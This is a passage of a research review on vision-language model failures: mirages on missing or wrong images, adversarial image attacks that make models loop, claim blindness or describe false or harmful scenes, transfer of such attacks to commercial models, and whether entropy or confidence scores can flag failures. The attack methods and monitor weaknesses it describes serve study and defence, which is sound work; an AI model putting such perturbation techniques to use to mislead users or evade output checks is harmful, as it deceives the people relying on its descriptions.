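Why do models answer without evidence in the first place? Ahmed and colleagues suggest that ordinary training gives them little reason not to. Compare the best possible model that uses images with the best possible one that ignores them. The difference in their average training loss is

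$$\mathcal{L}_{text} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

where the right-hand side is the amount of information that the image $V$ gives about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. Suppose 90% of the buses in a training set are red and the rest are blue. A model that sees the buses can reach a loss of 0, and one that always predicts red with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only about 0.33 nats. If the colours were evenly split, its loss would be 0.69. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model gains from looking. Ordinary training data also contains no blank or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model to decline them.

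The proposed remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the projection to match each question with its correct image and not with others. The second trains the language model on four versions of each question. One has the correct image and the normal answer. The other three teach the model to decline when the image is black, is the wrong one from the same field (such as a different chest X-ray), or comes from another field.

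Ahmed and colleagues applied this to ten open models in 15 training runs and tested each on 1,000 new questions. The mirage rate on unsuitable images fell in every run. It ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after. The table gives the averages over four runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Input and response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black image, mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
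| Wrong image from another field, mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same field, mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image, wrongful refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The remaining mirages mostly involve wrong images from the right field, which the model can only detect by noticing details. Training also causes a substantial and hard-to-predict number of wrongful refusals. Their rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% over the four runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. In one run on another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of valid questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. In one Qwen run, making the first word of a refusal less likely after training reduced wrongful refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%.

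The mirage rates are probably too high before and after training. When people checked 420 replies, they agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage labels, although the judge missed very few real ones.

Further experiments suggest that the unsuitable images matter. Training on valid images alone raised Qwen's mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Part of this rise may come from learning to give short answers, since telling the unmodified model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%. Training on refusals of unanswerable questions about valid images left the rate at 77.3%, whereas training on all four versions together brought it down to 6.1%. The 6.1% result used only the second stage, so the first may not add much.

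Declining to answer helps when a model lacks evidence, but not when it misreads the evidence it has. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on what a picture shows, TIDE left accuracy essentially unchanged, at 56.7% compared with 56.2%, so TIDE is unlikely to do much about subtle errors.

Neither the training nor the tests included adversarial images, and whether the method would help against them depends on where the false scenes come from. If an attack leaves the language model with useless visual tokens and the model invents a scene, training could teach it to decline instead. The trained Qwen model refused more often as Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images, which lends this some support. But if the perturbation produces tokens that look like a soccer match, the model has no sign that anything is missing and will probably describe the match.

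## Why one failure appears rather than another

Hoscilowicz and Janicki saw different failures in different settings. They give no counts, and they didn't try every combination of image and model.

| | Open models used to make the image | Open models not used to make it | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-image attack | All five types | Two printed examples: a false description and an incoherent reply | Mainly delusional output and language switching, with no collapse or blindness |
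| Patch | Mainly blindness and subtle error | No test | No test |

The first and last columns differ in several ways. The commercial models are far more capable, the attacker had no access to their weights, and the images reached them through a public website. Any of these differences could explain why collapse and blindness disappeared. Hoscilowicz and Janicki don't report failures separately for each open model, so one of the four could have produced most of the loops.

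The two rows are easier to compare because the attacked models were the same. A patch leaves about 92% of the screenshot untouched, so it makes sense that a model would still recognise a website but get the details wrong. Blindness is odder, since most of the picture is still there. Perhaps a square of coloured noise looks like a damaged file, and the models have learned to reply that they can't view damaged files. Putting random noise or a plain grey square in the same place would be an easy way to test this guess. If the models still reply that they see nothing, the optimised pattern isn't the cause.

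### Falling back under uncertainty

The most developed explanation comes from research on text-only models. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) argue that repetition, degenerate text and hallucination are all fallbacks that a language model uses when it lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. Repetition is the simplest, because text already in the context is at least plausible there. Degenerate text keeps a pattern and changes the details. Hallucination is the most complex, because the model has to invent something new that fits. Their main claim is that models shift from repetition towards hallucination as they become stronger, whether through more weights, more training text or additional training to follow instructions.

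To test this, they made models run out of knowledge. One prompt began a list with "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although there are only five. They wrote 95 such questions, each with at most 15 true answers. They also used 100 list questions based on Wikipedia, list questions about invented people, such as manga by an artist who doesn't exist, and biographies of people at five levels of fame. The models came from the Pythia, OLMo and Llama families and mostly used greedy decoding. Each item in a list counted as correct or hallucinated the first time it appeared and as a repetition after that.

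No answer about an invented person can be correct. Hallucinations made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion weights and over 30% from larger ones, while repetitions were less common in the larger models. The trend also held when the prompt didn't specify how many items to list. From smaller to larger Pythia models, repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

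Training had a similar effect. Early in training, Pythia-6.9B mainly repeated itself. Later it gave more correct answers and more false ones. Instruction training also tended to replace repetition with hallucination. The exception was Llama 3 70B, whose instruction-trained version often stopped early or changed the subject.

The decoding rule also affects which failure appears. As Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature for Pythia-12B, the model repeated itself less, hallucinated more and gave fewer correct answers. Random sampling can break a repetition, but it can also skip a correct answer that greedy decoding would have chosen.

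They also report a consistent order within a single output, from correct items to hallucinations to repetitions. To measure it, they label a correct item 3, a hallucination 2 and a repetition 1, and calculate

$$\mathrm{ShiftScore}(f_1,\ldots,f_n) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\mathbb{1}\left[f_{i+1} \ge f_i\right]$$

This is the share of steps at which the label stays the same or rises. In the order they describe, the labels fall, so the inequality is probably printed the wrong way round. Even with the inequality reversed, the score is weak evidence of an order. A list of five correct items, then ten hallucinations, then ten repetitions would score 1. The same list backwards would score 0.92, and a random order of the same items would average 0.67. A score well above random therefore shows that the labels come in blocks, but gives little evidence of which block comes first.

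The plot of all 95 lists from Pythia-12B is better evidence for the order, because the lists nearly always start with correct items. Repetitions come late partly by definition, since an item can't count as a repetition until it has appeared once.

### Does the account fit attacked images?

This explanation of the confusion attack's results holds only if the adversarial image leaves the model short of knowledge, the commercial models are stronger than the open ones, and the shift towards hallucination occurs when models describe images.

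If the attack destroys the image's content, the model is in much the same position as a model asked about an artist who doesn't exist. The existing evidence doesn't rule out that the altered pixels instead supply a false scene, in which case the model's description of that scene isn't a fallback.

The commercial models are almost certainly stronger than the open ones, but nobody seems to have tested whether the shift occurs with images. Ivgi and colleagues studied facts that a model recalls from training, and they leave to future work how models behave when the facts are in the prompt, as they are with an image. The LingoLoop attack drove Qwen2.5-VL-3B almost to the output limit but had less effect on the 7-billion-weight version. This gives a little indirect support for the shift, though output length is only a rough sign of looping.

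A better test is possible because some model families pair the same type of image encoder with language models of very different sizes. Li, Yang and colleagues attacked several such families in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. Their attack made captions from the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL about as inaccurate as those from the 72-billion-weight version, but they didn't sort the captions by type of failure. If the fallback account is right, the smaller model should produce more loops and the larger one more invented scenes.

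The account does fit the commercial models, which described invented scenes instead of collapsing. It also fits newer evidence that strong models readily invent what they can't see. Leading models of late 2025, for example, produced mirages when they received no image.

Blindness is a problem for this account. In the test with invented people, the Pythia models never produced an "I don't know" reply, and nearly all the instruction-trained models hallucinated more when prompted to list only facts they were sure of. The large, instruction-trained Llama 3 70B produced "I don't know" replies most readily. On this evidence, a reply like "I can't see the image" should be more common in strong models, but Hoscilowicz and Janicki saw it only in the small open ones. One possible reason is that developers often build open VLMs on text-only chat models, which may have been trained to reply that they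 can't view images. The reply would then have little to do with the model's strength.

Ivgi and colleagues didn't measure the language of the output, so the account doesn't cover language switching. The newest models they tested are also from 2024, and developers have since had time to train models to admit ignorance. The account is therefore a reasonable explanation for the lack of collapse, but it doesn't explain the rest of the pattern.

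### Weaker attacks, services, refusals and chance

The commercial models may have avoided collapse because the attack was weaker on them. Even among open models, it raised entropy far less in those that weren't used to make the image. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also reports that direct transfer works less well on commercial models and attributes this to a larger gap between the surrogate and target models.

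Li and colleagues' attack allows a rough comparison. They optimised images on one open encoder with a perturbation budget of 16/255, without targeting a particular wrong answer. GPT-4o then scored each caption from 0 to 100 for how close its meaning was to that of human captions.

| Model | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.5 | 26.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.8 | 27.2 |
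| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4.5 | 81.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0 | 39.1 |

The commercial models were more robust than two of these open models and about as robust as the third. Li and colleagues suspect that unknown differences in architecture protect the commercial models. Encoder size may also matter, since InternVL3 models with a 6-billion-parameter encoder were more robust than those with a 300-million-parameter one.

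If the weakness of transferred attacks explains the pattern, small open models should also stop collapsing when they receive a transferred image. The "Oh, Pluto!" reply is a single counterexample. Hoscilowicz and Janicki list it among their black-box transfer results, so it apparently came from a Qwen2.5-VL model that wasn't used to make the image. Settling the question would require counting the failure types on held-out open models. Researchers could also weaken a white-box attack until it raises entropy only as much as a transferred one does, then check whether loops and claims of blindness disappear.

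Commercial services may also process an image before the model receives it. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such processing weakens its own attack, which makes a model describe a picture of the attacker's choice. On six commercial models, the average success rate was 85.5% without processing, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 60.5% after a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Ordinary compression therefore weakens a good attack only slightly, and smoothing weakens it much more. The basic attack of Hoscilowicz and Janicki may be more fragile. Resizing and compressing their images, as a commercial service might, before giving them to the open models would show whether processing alone removes collapse.

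Sampling could change the type of failure without weakening the attack. If the open models used greedy decoding and the commercial ones used sampling, some loops could have turned into false descriptions for that reason alone, as in the tests on Pythia. Hoscilowicz and Janicki don't report their decoding settings. Sampling doesn't reliably stop loops, since it hardly shortened the outputs under the LingoLoop attack. Running the same images on the open models with both decoding rules would test this explanation and take little work.

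A service can also check the output. A program can easily detect a repetitive reply and cut it off, but catching a false description requires checking it against the picture. The examples in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) suggest that fluent errors do get through. In one, three commercial assistants, used through their ordinary browser interfaces, described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. A researcher could test whether services hide loops by running a large open model directly and then through a company that hosts it, and comparing the replies.

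Refusal training could replace some failures with refusals. Without it, Grok 4 might have looped or claimed to see nothing instead of writing about a "jailbreak image". But Grok 4 was the only model that refused, so refusals can't explain the other models' failures. Giving the same images to one open VLM before and after its safety training would test whether the training has this effect.

The pattern may also be partly chance. The table of commercial results contains six false descriptions, and they all came from two images. Suppose that 20% of failures in commercial models were really collapses. If the six were independent, the probability of seeing no collapse among them would be

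$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

So a study of this size would miss collapse about a quarter of the time. Finding none in six is also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 39%. Hoscilowicz and Janicki print a few other replies, but not nearly enough to rule out a moderate rate. If the true rate were 5%, a study would need 59 failed replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. The small sample is the most serious objection, because it means there may be no difference to explain. It is also the easiest to answer, by submitting more images and asking for several replies to each.

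### Transfer to commercial models in 2026

GPT-5.1, GPT-o3 and GPT-4o are no longer current, and newer attacks transfer far better than the one that disturbed them. Jia and colleagues tested the most recent targets, five commercial models, in August 2026, using 1,000 pairs of pictures and a perturbation limit of 16/255.

| Model | Best earlier attack | Attack of Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
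| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The attack optimises the image on five open encoders at once. It pulls the vector for the whole image towards that of the target picture, and it also sorts the patches of both pictures into ten groups and matches similar groups to each other. In every round it varies the brightness and colour balance of the image, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel values. In a smaller test on six slightly older models, removing this variation lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%. (That test used only 100 pairs, which were apparently easy ones, because the full attack reached 75.0% on the same models with all 1,000.)

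These success rates don't show how the models failed. GPT-4o compared the description of the altered picture with the description of the target, and a similarity of at least 0.5 counted as a success. About a third of the attempts on the five newest models did not succeed. Those replies could be correct descriptions, refusals, loops or descriptions of some third scene, all counted together. The prompt also asked for no more than 25 words, which left little room for a loop to develop.

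*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (May 2026) has the same gap. It covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, including versions that reason before they answer, and reports its results as success rates and similarity scores.

*On Success and Simplicity* (July 2026) changes the image by at most 2/255, replaces one word in a caption, and asks the model whether the two match. The attack succeeded on 56.4% of pairs with GPT-5.4 and 45.2% with GPT-5.5. This test can't show what the model would have written about the image. Replacing a word also complicates the result, because the new caption may really not match the image.

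The September study by Nie and colleagues includes an image made from a picture of a camera and aimed at a street scene. Some models mentioned composite or distorted content in it, and they disagreed about the location and the objects. This resembles the merged scenes that Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar got from Qwen3-VL, but Nie and colleagues present it as an example and don't count how often it happened.

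In nearly all these attacks, the attacker chooses the description the model should give, so they would mostly produce fluent false descriptions even in a model that tends to collapse under other attacks. Li and colleagues' attack is more relevant to the confusion study because it has no target description. They sort captions into four grades of severity, and 55.3% of those from the open models fell into the two worst. But a repetition loop and a confident description of the wrong scene would both get the worst grade, since neither has much to do with the picture.

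As of early October 2026, there appear to be no published tests of any of these attacks on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, and apparently no one has tried the confusion attack on a model newer than Gemini 3.0. A better study is possible with existing tools. An untargeted attack that transfers at 16/255 could produce hundreds of failed replies from current commercial models, and sorting them by type would show whether collapse and blindness are really absent.

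## What entropy says about the type of failure

Hoscilowicz and Janicki link the type of failure to how much entropy rises. In their full-image tests on the attacked models, collapse typically came with the highest entropy, while subtle errors and delusional output came with smaller rises. If this pattern holds, entropy would help predict how a model will fail. But the evidence is thin, and "entropy" can mean uncertainty about the first word, about every word in the answer, or about what the answer means, and one of these can rise while another falls.

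### An ordering without numbers

Hoscilowicz and Janicki report no entropy value for any type of failure. Their ordering covers only three of the five types, leaving out language switching and blindness.

Even if the ordering is accurate for the observed outputs, something other than entropy could explain it. The attack raised entropy most when it had no limit on pixel changes. Without that limit, the image may also no longer show the website, so collapse and high entropy might occur together only because both result from a ruined picture. The choice of model could have the same effect. In the setting with the highest average, the ECR was 6.84 for Qwen3-VL and 3.69 for LLaVA-1.6. If Qwen3-VL is also more prone to loops, collapse will seem to go with high entropy. A fair test would fix the model and the limit on pixel changes, make many images with different entropies, and have someone label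 the outputs without seeing the entropy values.

The patches are a partial exception to the ordering. They mostly caused blindness and subtle errors, and Hoscilowicz and Janicki write that this was largely independent of entropy. However, the patch ratios ran only from 1.03 to 2.46, compared with 1.94 to 6.84 for full images at the same unlimited budget, so perhaps no patch raised entropy enough to cause collapse. Subtle errors at low ratios fit the ordering, but entropy doesn't explain why a patch sometimes led to a claim of blindness instead.

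With no limit on the pixel changes, images made with a learning rate of 0.5 transferred the most entropy to held-out open models. But 0.5 was the only learning rate whose images affected no commercial model.

This comparison may be unfair, because the two sets of images may come from different groups of attacked models. Each held-out image came from two models of one family, but Hoscilowicz and Janicki don't specify which models they used for the commercial test. If they used all four, the ratios on the attacked models are the better guide, and a rate of 0.5 did worst on those models. The commercial results would then fit the entropy measurements better than they appear to. Either way, these results are evidence only about whether a model fails, not how it fails.

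### First token, whole output and meaning

The confusion attack targets only the entropy of the first token. For a whole caption, researchers usually take the average or maximum entropy over its tokens. These measures all depend on wording. *HEDGE* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations in VLMs, notes that scores based on token probabilities are sensitive to paraphrase.

Semantic entropy is an attempt to fix this. The tester samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates entropy over the groups. *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) writes it as

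$$H_{sem}(v) = -\sum_{s} P(s \mid v)\,\ln P(s \mid v)$$

where $v$ is the image and $P(s \mid v)$ is the total probability of all the answers with meaning $s$.

A small example shows how far these measures can disagree. All of its probabilities are made up. Call a position "easy" if one token has a probability of 0.99 and one other has 0.01, which gives an entropy of 0.06 nats. Now take four outputs:

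- A correct caption has 20 tokens. Fifteen are easy, and at the other five the model is choosing between four equally likely synonyms.
- A loop has 100 tokens. At the first, 20 tokens are equally likely. At the second, five are. At each of the next eight, the model splits its probability 0.8 to 0.2, and the remaining 90 are easy.
- An unstable false caption has 20 tokens, all easy except the name of a sport, where the model gives soccer 0.3, hockey 0.25, rugby 0.25 and tennis 0.2.
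- A stable false caption is the same except that soccer has 0.99 and hockey 0.01.

| Invented output | First token | Average | Maximum | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct caption | 0.06 | 0.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Loop | 3.00 | 0.14 | 3.00 | Unclear |
| Unstable false caption | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Stable false caption | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

(The semantic column assumes that only the name of the sport changes the meaning. It has no clear value for a loop, since repeated fragments may not mean anything.)

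The loop has by far the highest entropy at its first token, but the correct caption has the highest average entropy because it could use so many synonyms. Semantic entropy is high for the unstable false caption but barely rises for the stable one.

Tests of semantic entropy on disturbed images are not very encouraging either. In *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking*, semantic entropy rose slightly both when images were blurred and when they were mixed with another background, and it didn't distinguish the disturbance that leads to hallucination. One reason is that it combines two kinds of uncertainty. A model's answers about the number on a bus may vary because the photo is too blurry for anyone to read, or because the model is poor at reading numbers. None of the test images were adversarial, and there seem to be no published measurements of semantic entropy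 for images from the confusion attack.

### High entropy before a loop, low entropy inside it

The link between collapse and peak entropy seems to contradict other research on loops. Mahaut and Franzon found that a text model assigns each repeated token a probability near 1 as a loop continues. Xu and colleagues describe loops as a low-entropy state. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that transcribe documents, describes how a single token or sequence dominates the next-token distribution and repeats indefinitely.

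Most of the contradiction comes from measuring entropy at different positions in the output. Hoscilowicz and Janicki measure it before the model has written anything, and the others measure it when the model is already repeating itself. The invented loop has high entropy at the first token (3.00 nats) and low entropy at each of the last 90 tokens (0.06 nats).

If the model samples its tokens, high entropy throughout would make an exact loop very unlikely. With 20 equally likely tokens at every step, the chance of repeating a given ten-token phrase even once is 1 in 20¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, so the model would write incoherent text instead. Greedy decoding can still loop, because the same token can rank first in every cycle even when its lead is tiny. This fits the distinction Lee and colleagues draw between entering a loop and staying in it. A flat distribution at the start may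 push the model into an odd phrase that it then begins to repeat, but the loop lasts only if the probabilities become concentrated again.

It also explains why Ivgi and colleagues found less repetition in a text model at higher temperatures. A higher temperature flattens the distribution at every step, including the steps inside a loop, so the model has more chances to leave it. The confusion attack, by contrast, targets only the first step.

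This is a plausible reconstruction, because nobody appears to have published the per-token entropy of an attacked VLM as it collapses. It would be easy to record on the open models. If the reconstruction is right, entropy should start high and fall sharply around the second or third cycle. If entropy stays high, the output is probably word salad, which a labeller might also have called collapse.

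### Perplexity under an attack on the visual tokens

*Break the Visual Perception* reports some of the few published measurements of a VLM's uncertainty over whole answers to adversarial images. Its attack, VT-Attack, damages the visual tokens and isn't designed to raise entropy, so any rise in uncertainty is a side effect. The paper measures uncertainty as perplexity. The last two columns convert this to the geometric mean probability per token, which is 1 divided by the perplexity.

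| Model | Perplexity, clean | Perplexity, attacked | Typical probability, clean | Typical probability, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 1.716 | 4.505 | 58% | 22% |
| BLIP-2 | 2.443 | 3.013 | 41% | 33% |
| mPLUG-Owl-2 | 1.973 | 2.528 | 51% | 40% |

LLaVA became much less certain, while BLIP-2 and mPLUG-Owl-2 became only slightly less certain. The captions from all three were badly wrong, which suggests that a model can fail without a large rise in uncertainty.

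One part of the attack only pushes the encoder's summary of the image away from a correct caption. Used alone on LLaVA, it lowered the captions' CLIP score from 31.94 to 22.81. The full attack lowered it to 20.33, so this part accounted for almost 80% of the drop. Yet it raised perplexity only from 1.716 to 2.165. The rest of the attack lowered the CLIP score only a little further but more than doubled the perplexity. With BLIP-2, the same part produced the highest perplexity, 3.261, although its captions fitted the pictures slightly better than those from the full attack.

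These perplexities are averages over many captions and mix different types of failure. LLaVA sometimes looped under this attack, and a long loop should lower perplexity because its tokens are predictable. Averaging a few loops with a few confused captions could produce an unremarkable number. Separate perplexities for each type of failure would be much more informative.

### Hallucinated nouns

Entropy at individual words is more informative than an average over a whole caption. In *First Logit Boosting*, Ha, Baek and So (2026) measured it without an attacker. They asked for detailed descriptions of the 1,004 images in AMBER, a dataset that lists objects that are and aren't in each picture. Just before the model named an object, the average entropy was 1.948 if the object was in the picture (2,949 nouns) and 3.265 if it wasn't (589 nouns). If these values are in nats, they are equivalent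 to choosing among roughly 7 and 26 equally likely tokens, respectively.

This large gap supports the idea that models tend to invent objects where they are uncertain. But some of it may come from the random sampling Ha and colleagues used, which is more likely to draw an unlikely word when the distribution is flat. They also found that false objects become more likely later in a caption, so the two groups of nouns probably differ in position too.

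High entropy before a noun doesn't mean the noun is probably false. The average entropy for nouns after "a" was 3.190, almost as high as for hallucinated nouns, but in a related count, the nouns after "a" included 853 names of real objects and 248 of false ones. "A" usually introduces something new, and a caption for a picture of a kitchen can correctly continue in many ways. "The" usually refers to something the caption has already mentioned, which leaves fewer options, and the average entropy after it was 2.001.

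Ha and colleagues also changed the entropy indirectly. Their method saves the scores from the first step of the caption, where the picture has the most influence, and adds a fraction of them to the scores at each later step. This roughly halved the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture, from 11.9% to 5.7%, but average entropy before nouns fell only from 2.305 to 2.181. Most of the benefit came from making the model more likely to begin sentences with "The".

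The entropy difference between correct and hallucinated answers becomes small when every token counts equally. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of answer from ten language models on eight sets of text questions, again with no attacker. They collected 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The median difference in token entropy was 0.192 standard deviations. If both distributions were normal, a random token from a hallucinated answer would have higher entropy than one from a correct answer only about 55% of the time.

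Comparing averages misses some of the difference, though. When Villani and colleagues shifted the two groups to have the same mean, the shapes of their distributions still differed significantly in all 80 combinations. This makes sense if most words in a false answer are routine and only a few important ones are uncertain.

### Where an attacked caption goes wrong

He and colleagues studied whether those few uncertain words are also where an attack does its damage. They propose that at some positions, such as after "A man is holding a", many continuations are possible, and the one the model picks shapes the rest of the caption. At the positions in between, the model mostly completes a phrase that its earlier words have already determined.

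They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 1,000 photographs and a perturbation budget of 8/255. For each photograph, they first let the model write a normal caption and measured the entropy at every position. They selected the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, a set called $S$, and altered the image to raise the average entropy there:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} H_t\big(f_\theta(v, \tilde{x})\big)$$

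Here $v$ is the image, $f_\theta$ is the model and $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt plus the caption so far. The attack ran for 300 rounds and normally reselected the positions every 50 rounds, because the caption changes as the image changes.

In the initial test, only about 2% of the captions remained correct and harmless. Between 20% and 32% had harmful content, and most of the others were wrong but harmless. In one example, a caption about someone holding a spoon changed to describe a person with a rope around the neck.

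The evidence for forks comes from the flip rate, which is how often the attack changes the most probable token at a position. Flip rates were high at the uncertain positions and low at the others. The 15 most vulnerable words in Qwen's captions had flip rates from 0.75 to 0.96, and the same words had rates of at least 0.7 in the other two models.

Arithmetic explains part of this. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, changing the difference between their scores by about 0.18 is enough to swap them. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the change must be about 4.6, roughly 25 times as large. Any attack would therefore flip uncertain positions more easily, whether or not they matter to the meaning.

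To see whether attacking the uncertain positions is enough to ruin a caption, He and colleagues compared an attack on them with an attack on every position. For the first attack, they used EGA, an improved version that also targets any position where the normal caption contains one of 100 words that flipped often in earlier attacks. EGA can therefore cover more than 20% of the positions, although the paper usually describes it as covering 20%. Caption loss is the drop in CIDEr, which measures similarity to reference captions.

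| Model | Wrong captions, 20% → all | Caption loss, 20% → all | Harmful captions, 20% → all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.8% → 95.0% | 0.883 → 0.894 | 34.9% → 30.1% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 93.8% → 94.9% | 0.862 → 0.885 | 30.2% → 25.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.1% → 93.7% | 0.846 → 0.853 | 38.6% → 34.0% |

Targeting only the uncertain positions did almost as much damage as targeting all positions. This supports the claim that a minority of positions is enough, but not the paper's stronger claim that 20% is a "sweet spot" where captions suffer most, since targeting all positions did slightly more damage for every model. The narrower attack mainly produced more harmful content.

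How much more is uncertain. An appendix reports that harmful captions for Qwen rise by only about 5 percentage points when the attack covers all positions, whereas the table has 30.1%. The two versions of the attack differ somewhat, but the gap seems too large for that to explain. The labels are also only moderately reliable, since the kappa between the automated judge and the majority of human annotators was 0.58, close to the 0.62 between the humans themselves.

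Another experiment in the same study weakens the case for entropy in particular. He and colleagues ranked the positions by entropy and attacked one tenth of them at a time. The text reports harmful content in roughly 19% to 24% of captions when they attacked the most uncertain tenth, 20% to 25% for the middle of the ranking and 10% to 20% for the bottom. By these figures, the confident positions were less vulnerable but still not safe, and the most uncertain tenth was no more vulnerable than the middle.

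The list of 100 words worked slightly better than entropy for choosing positions. Choosing by entropy alone gave a caption loss of 0.807 and harmful content in 28.2% of captions. The list alone gave 0.843 and 30.1%, and both together gave 0.869 and 34.6%. The list comes from earlier attacks, so it directly records which words tend to flip. Entropy seems to be a decent substitute when that information isn't available.

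Once a wrong word is in the caption, it affects the words that follow. The total probability of harmful words rose at the attacked positions and stayed higher over the next several positions. In the image-swap test described earlier, some harmful content persisted without the adversarial image, which also suggests that earlier words influence later ones. He and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping the adversarial image and replacing the text with the normal caption or a cleaned-up version, and this also reduced harmful content considerably. They call the image the primary trigger in the main text, but in the appendix they stress how much harm remained after the image swap. The safest reading is that the image starts the error and the text helps to keep it going.

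In the study by He and colleagues, entropy mostly measures the uncertainty in a caption before the attack has changed it, which shows where the caption is easy to alter. They don't report the entropy of the final wrong captions or sort them into loops, language switching and invented scenes, so their results can't be used to test the ordering that Hoscilowicz and Janicki propose.

### Raising entropy and finding it

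Attacks that raise entropy, such as EGA, make models fail, but entropy itself may not be the cause. The pixel changes that flatten the distribution may also destroy the information in the visual tokens, and that loss could cause both the uncertainty and the nonsensical output. Ordinary PGD, which doesn't target entropy, spoiled nearly as many captions.

A failed output doesn't imply high entropy. A model deep in a loop assigns almost all the probability to one next word. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar's attack made Qwen3-VL describe a cat that wasn't there by making the visual tokens resemble those of a real cat picture. There is no obvious reason why those tokens would lead to higher entropy than an ordinary photo would. GPT-5.1's soccer match could be either the stable or the unstable kind of false caption from the invented example, and a single reply isn't enough to tell which.

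Villani and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for text models. If a model gives a false answer with high probability, its token entropies can look just like those of a correct answer. If the two entropy distributions are identical, no test based on them can distinguish the false answer from the correct one, however long the output is.

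## Whether confidence scores warn of a failure

A system that runs a VLM could withhold an answer, or pass it to a person, when the answer's confidence score is low. A confidence score is any number meant to show how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers have tested these scores mostly on images with natural damage, such as blur, compression and poor light. An attacker chooses pixel changes specifically to disrupt the model, so a score that works on a blurred photo may still fail on an adversarial image.

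### Calibration and AUROC

A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

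where $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in group $m$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is its average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 45 of them are right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 with a confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right, which is 60%. The first group is off by 0.15 and the second by 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. If three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the correct answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

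A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, because the score is the same for right and wrong answers. If damage to the image then cuts its accuracy to 20% and its confidence stays at 90%, the ECE rises to 0.7.

A strong attack may leave hardly any correct answers to rank. The entropy attack MIE, for example, spoiled about 94% of captions. A monitor then mainly needs a score that is lower for attacked images than for clean ones. AUROC can measure this too, so it is important to check which two groups a study compares.

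### Four kinds of score

The cheapest score is the average probability of the tokens that the model wrote. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, calculates it as

$$c = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_T}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_1$ to $p_T$ are the probabilities that the model gave them as it wrote. The operator needs access to the probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

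Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. You can ask for it on any service, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer.

Agreement scores, such as semantic entropy, measure whether a model's answers mean the same thing when it is asked the same question several times. They don't require access to the model's weights, but the model has to generate several answers for each score.

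A probe can also supply a score, but it needs access to the model's internal activity and labelled examples to learn from.

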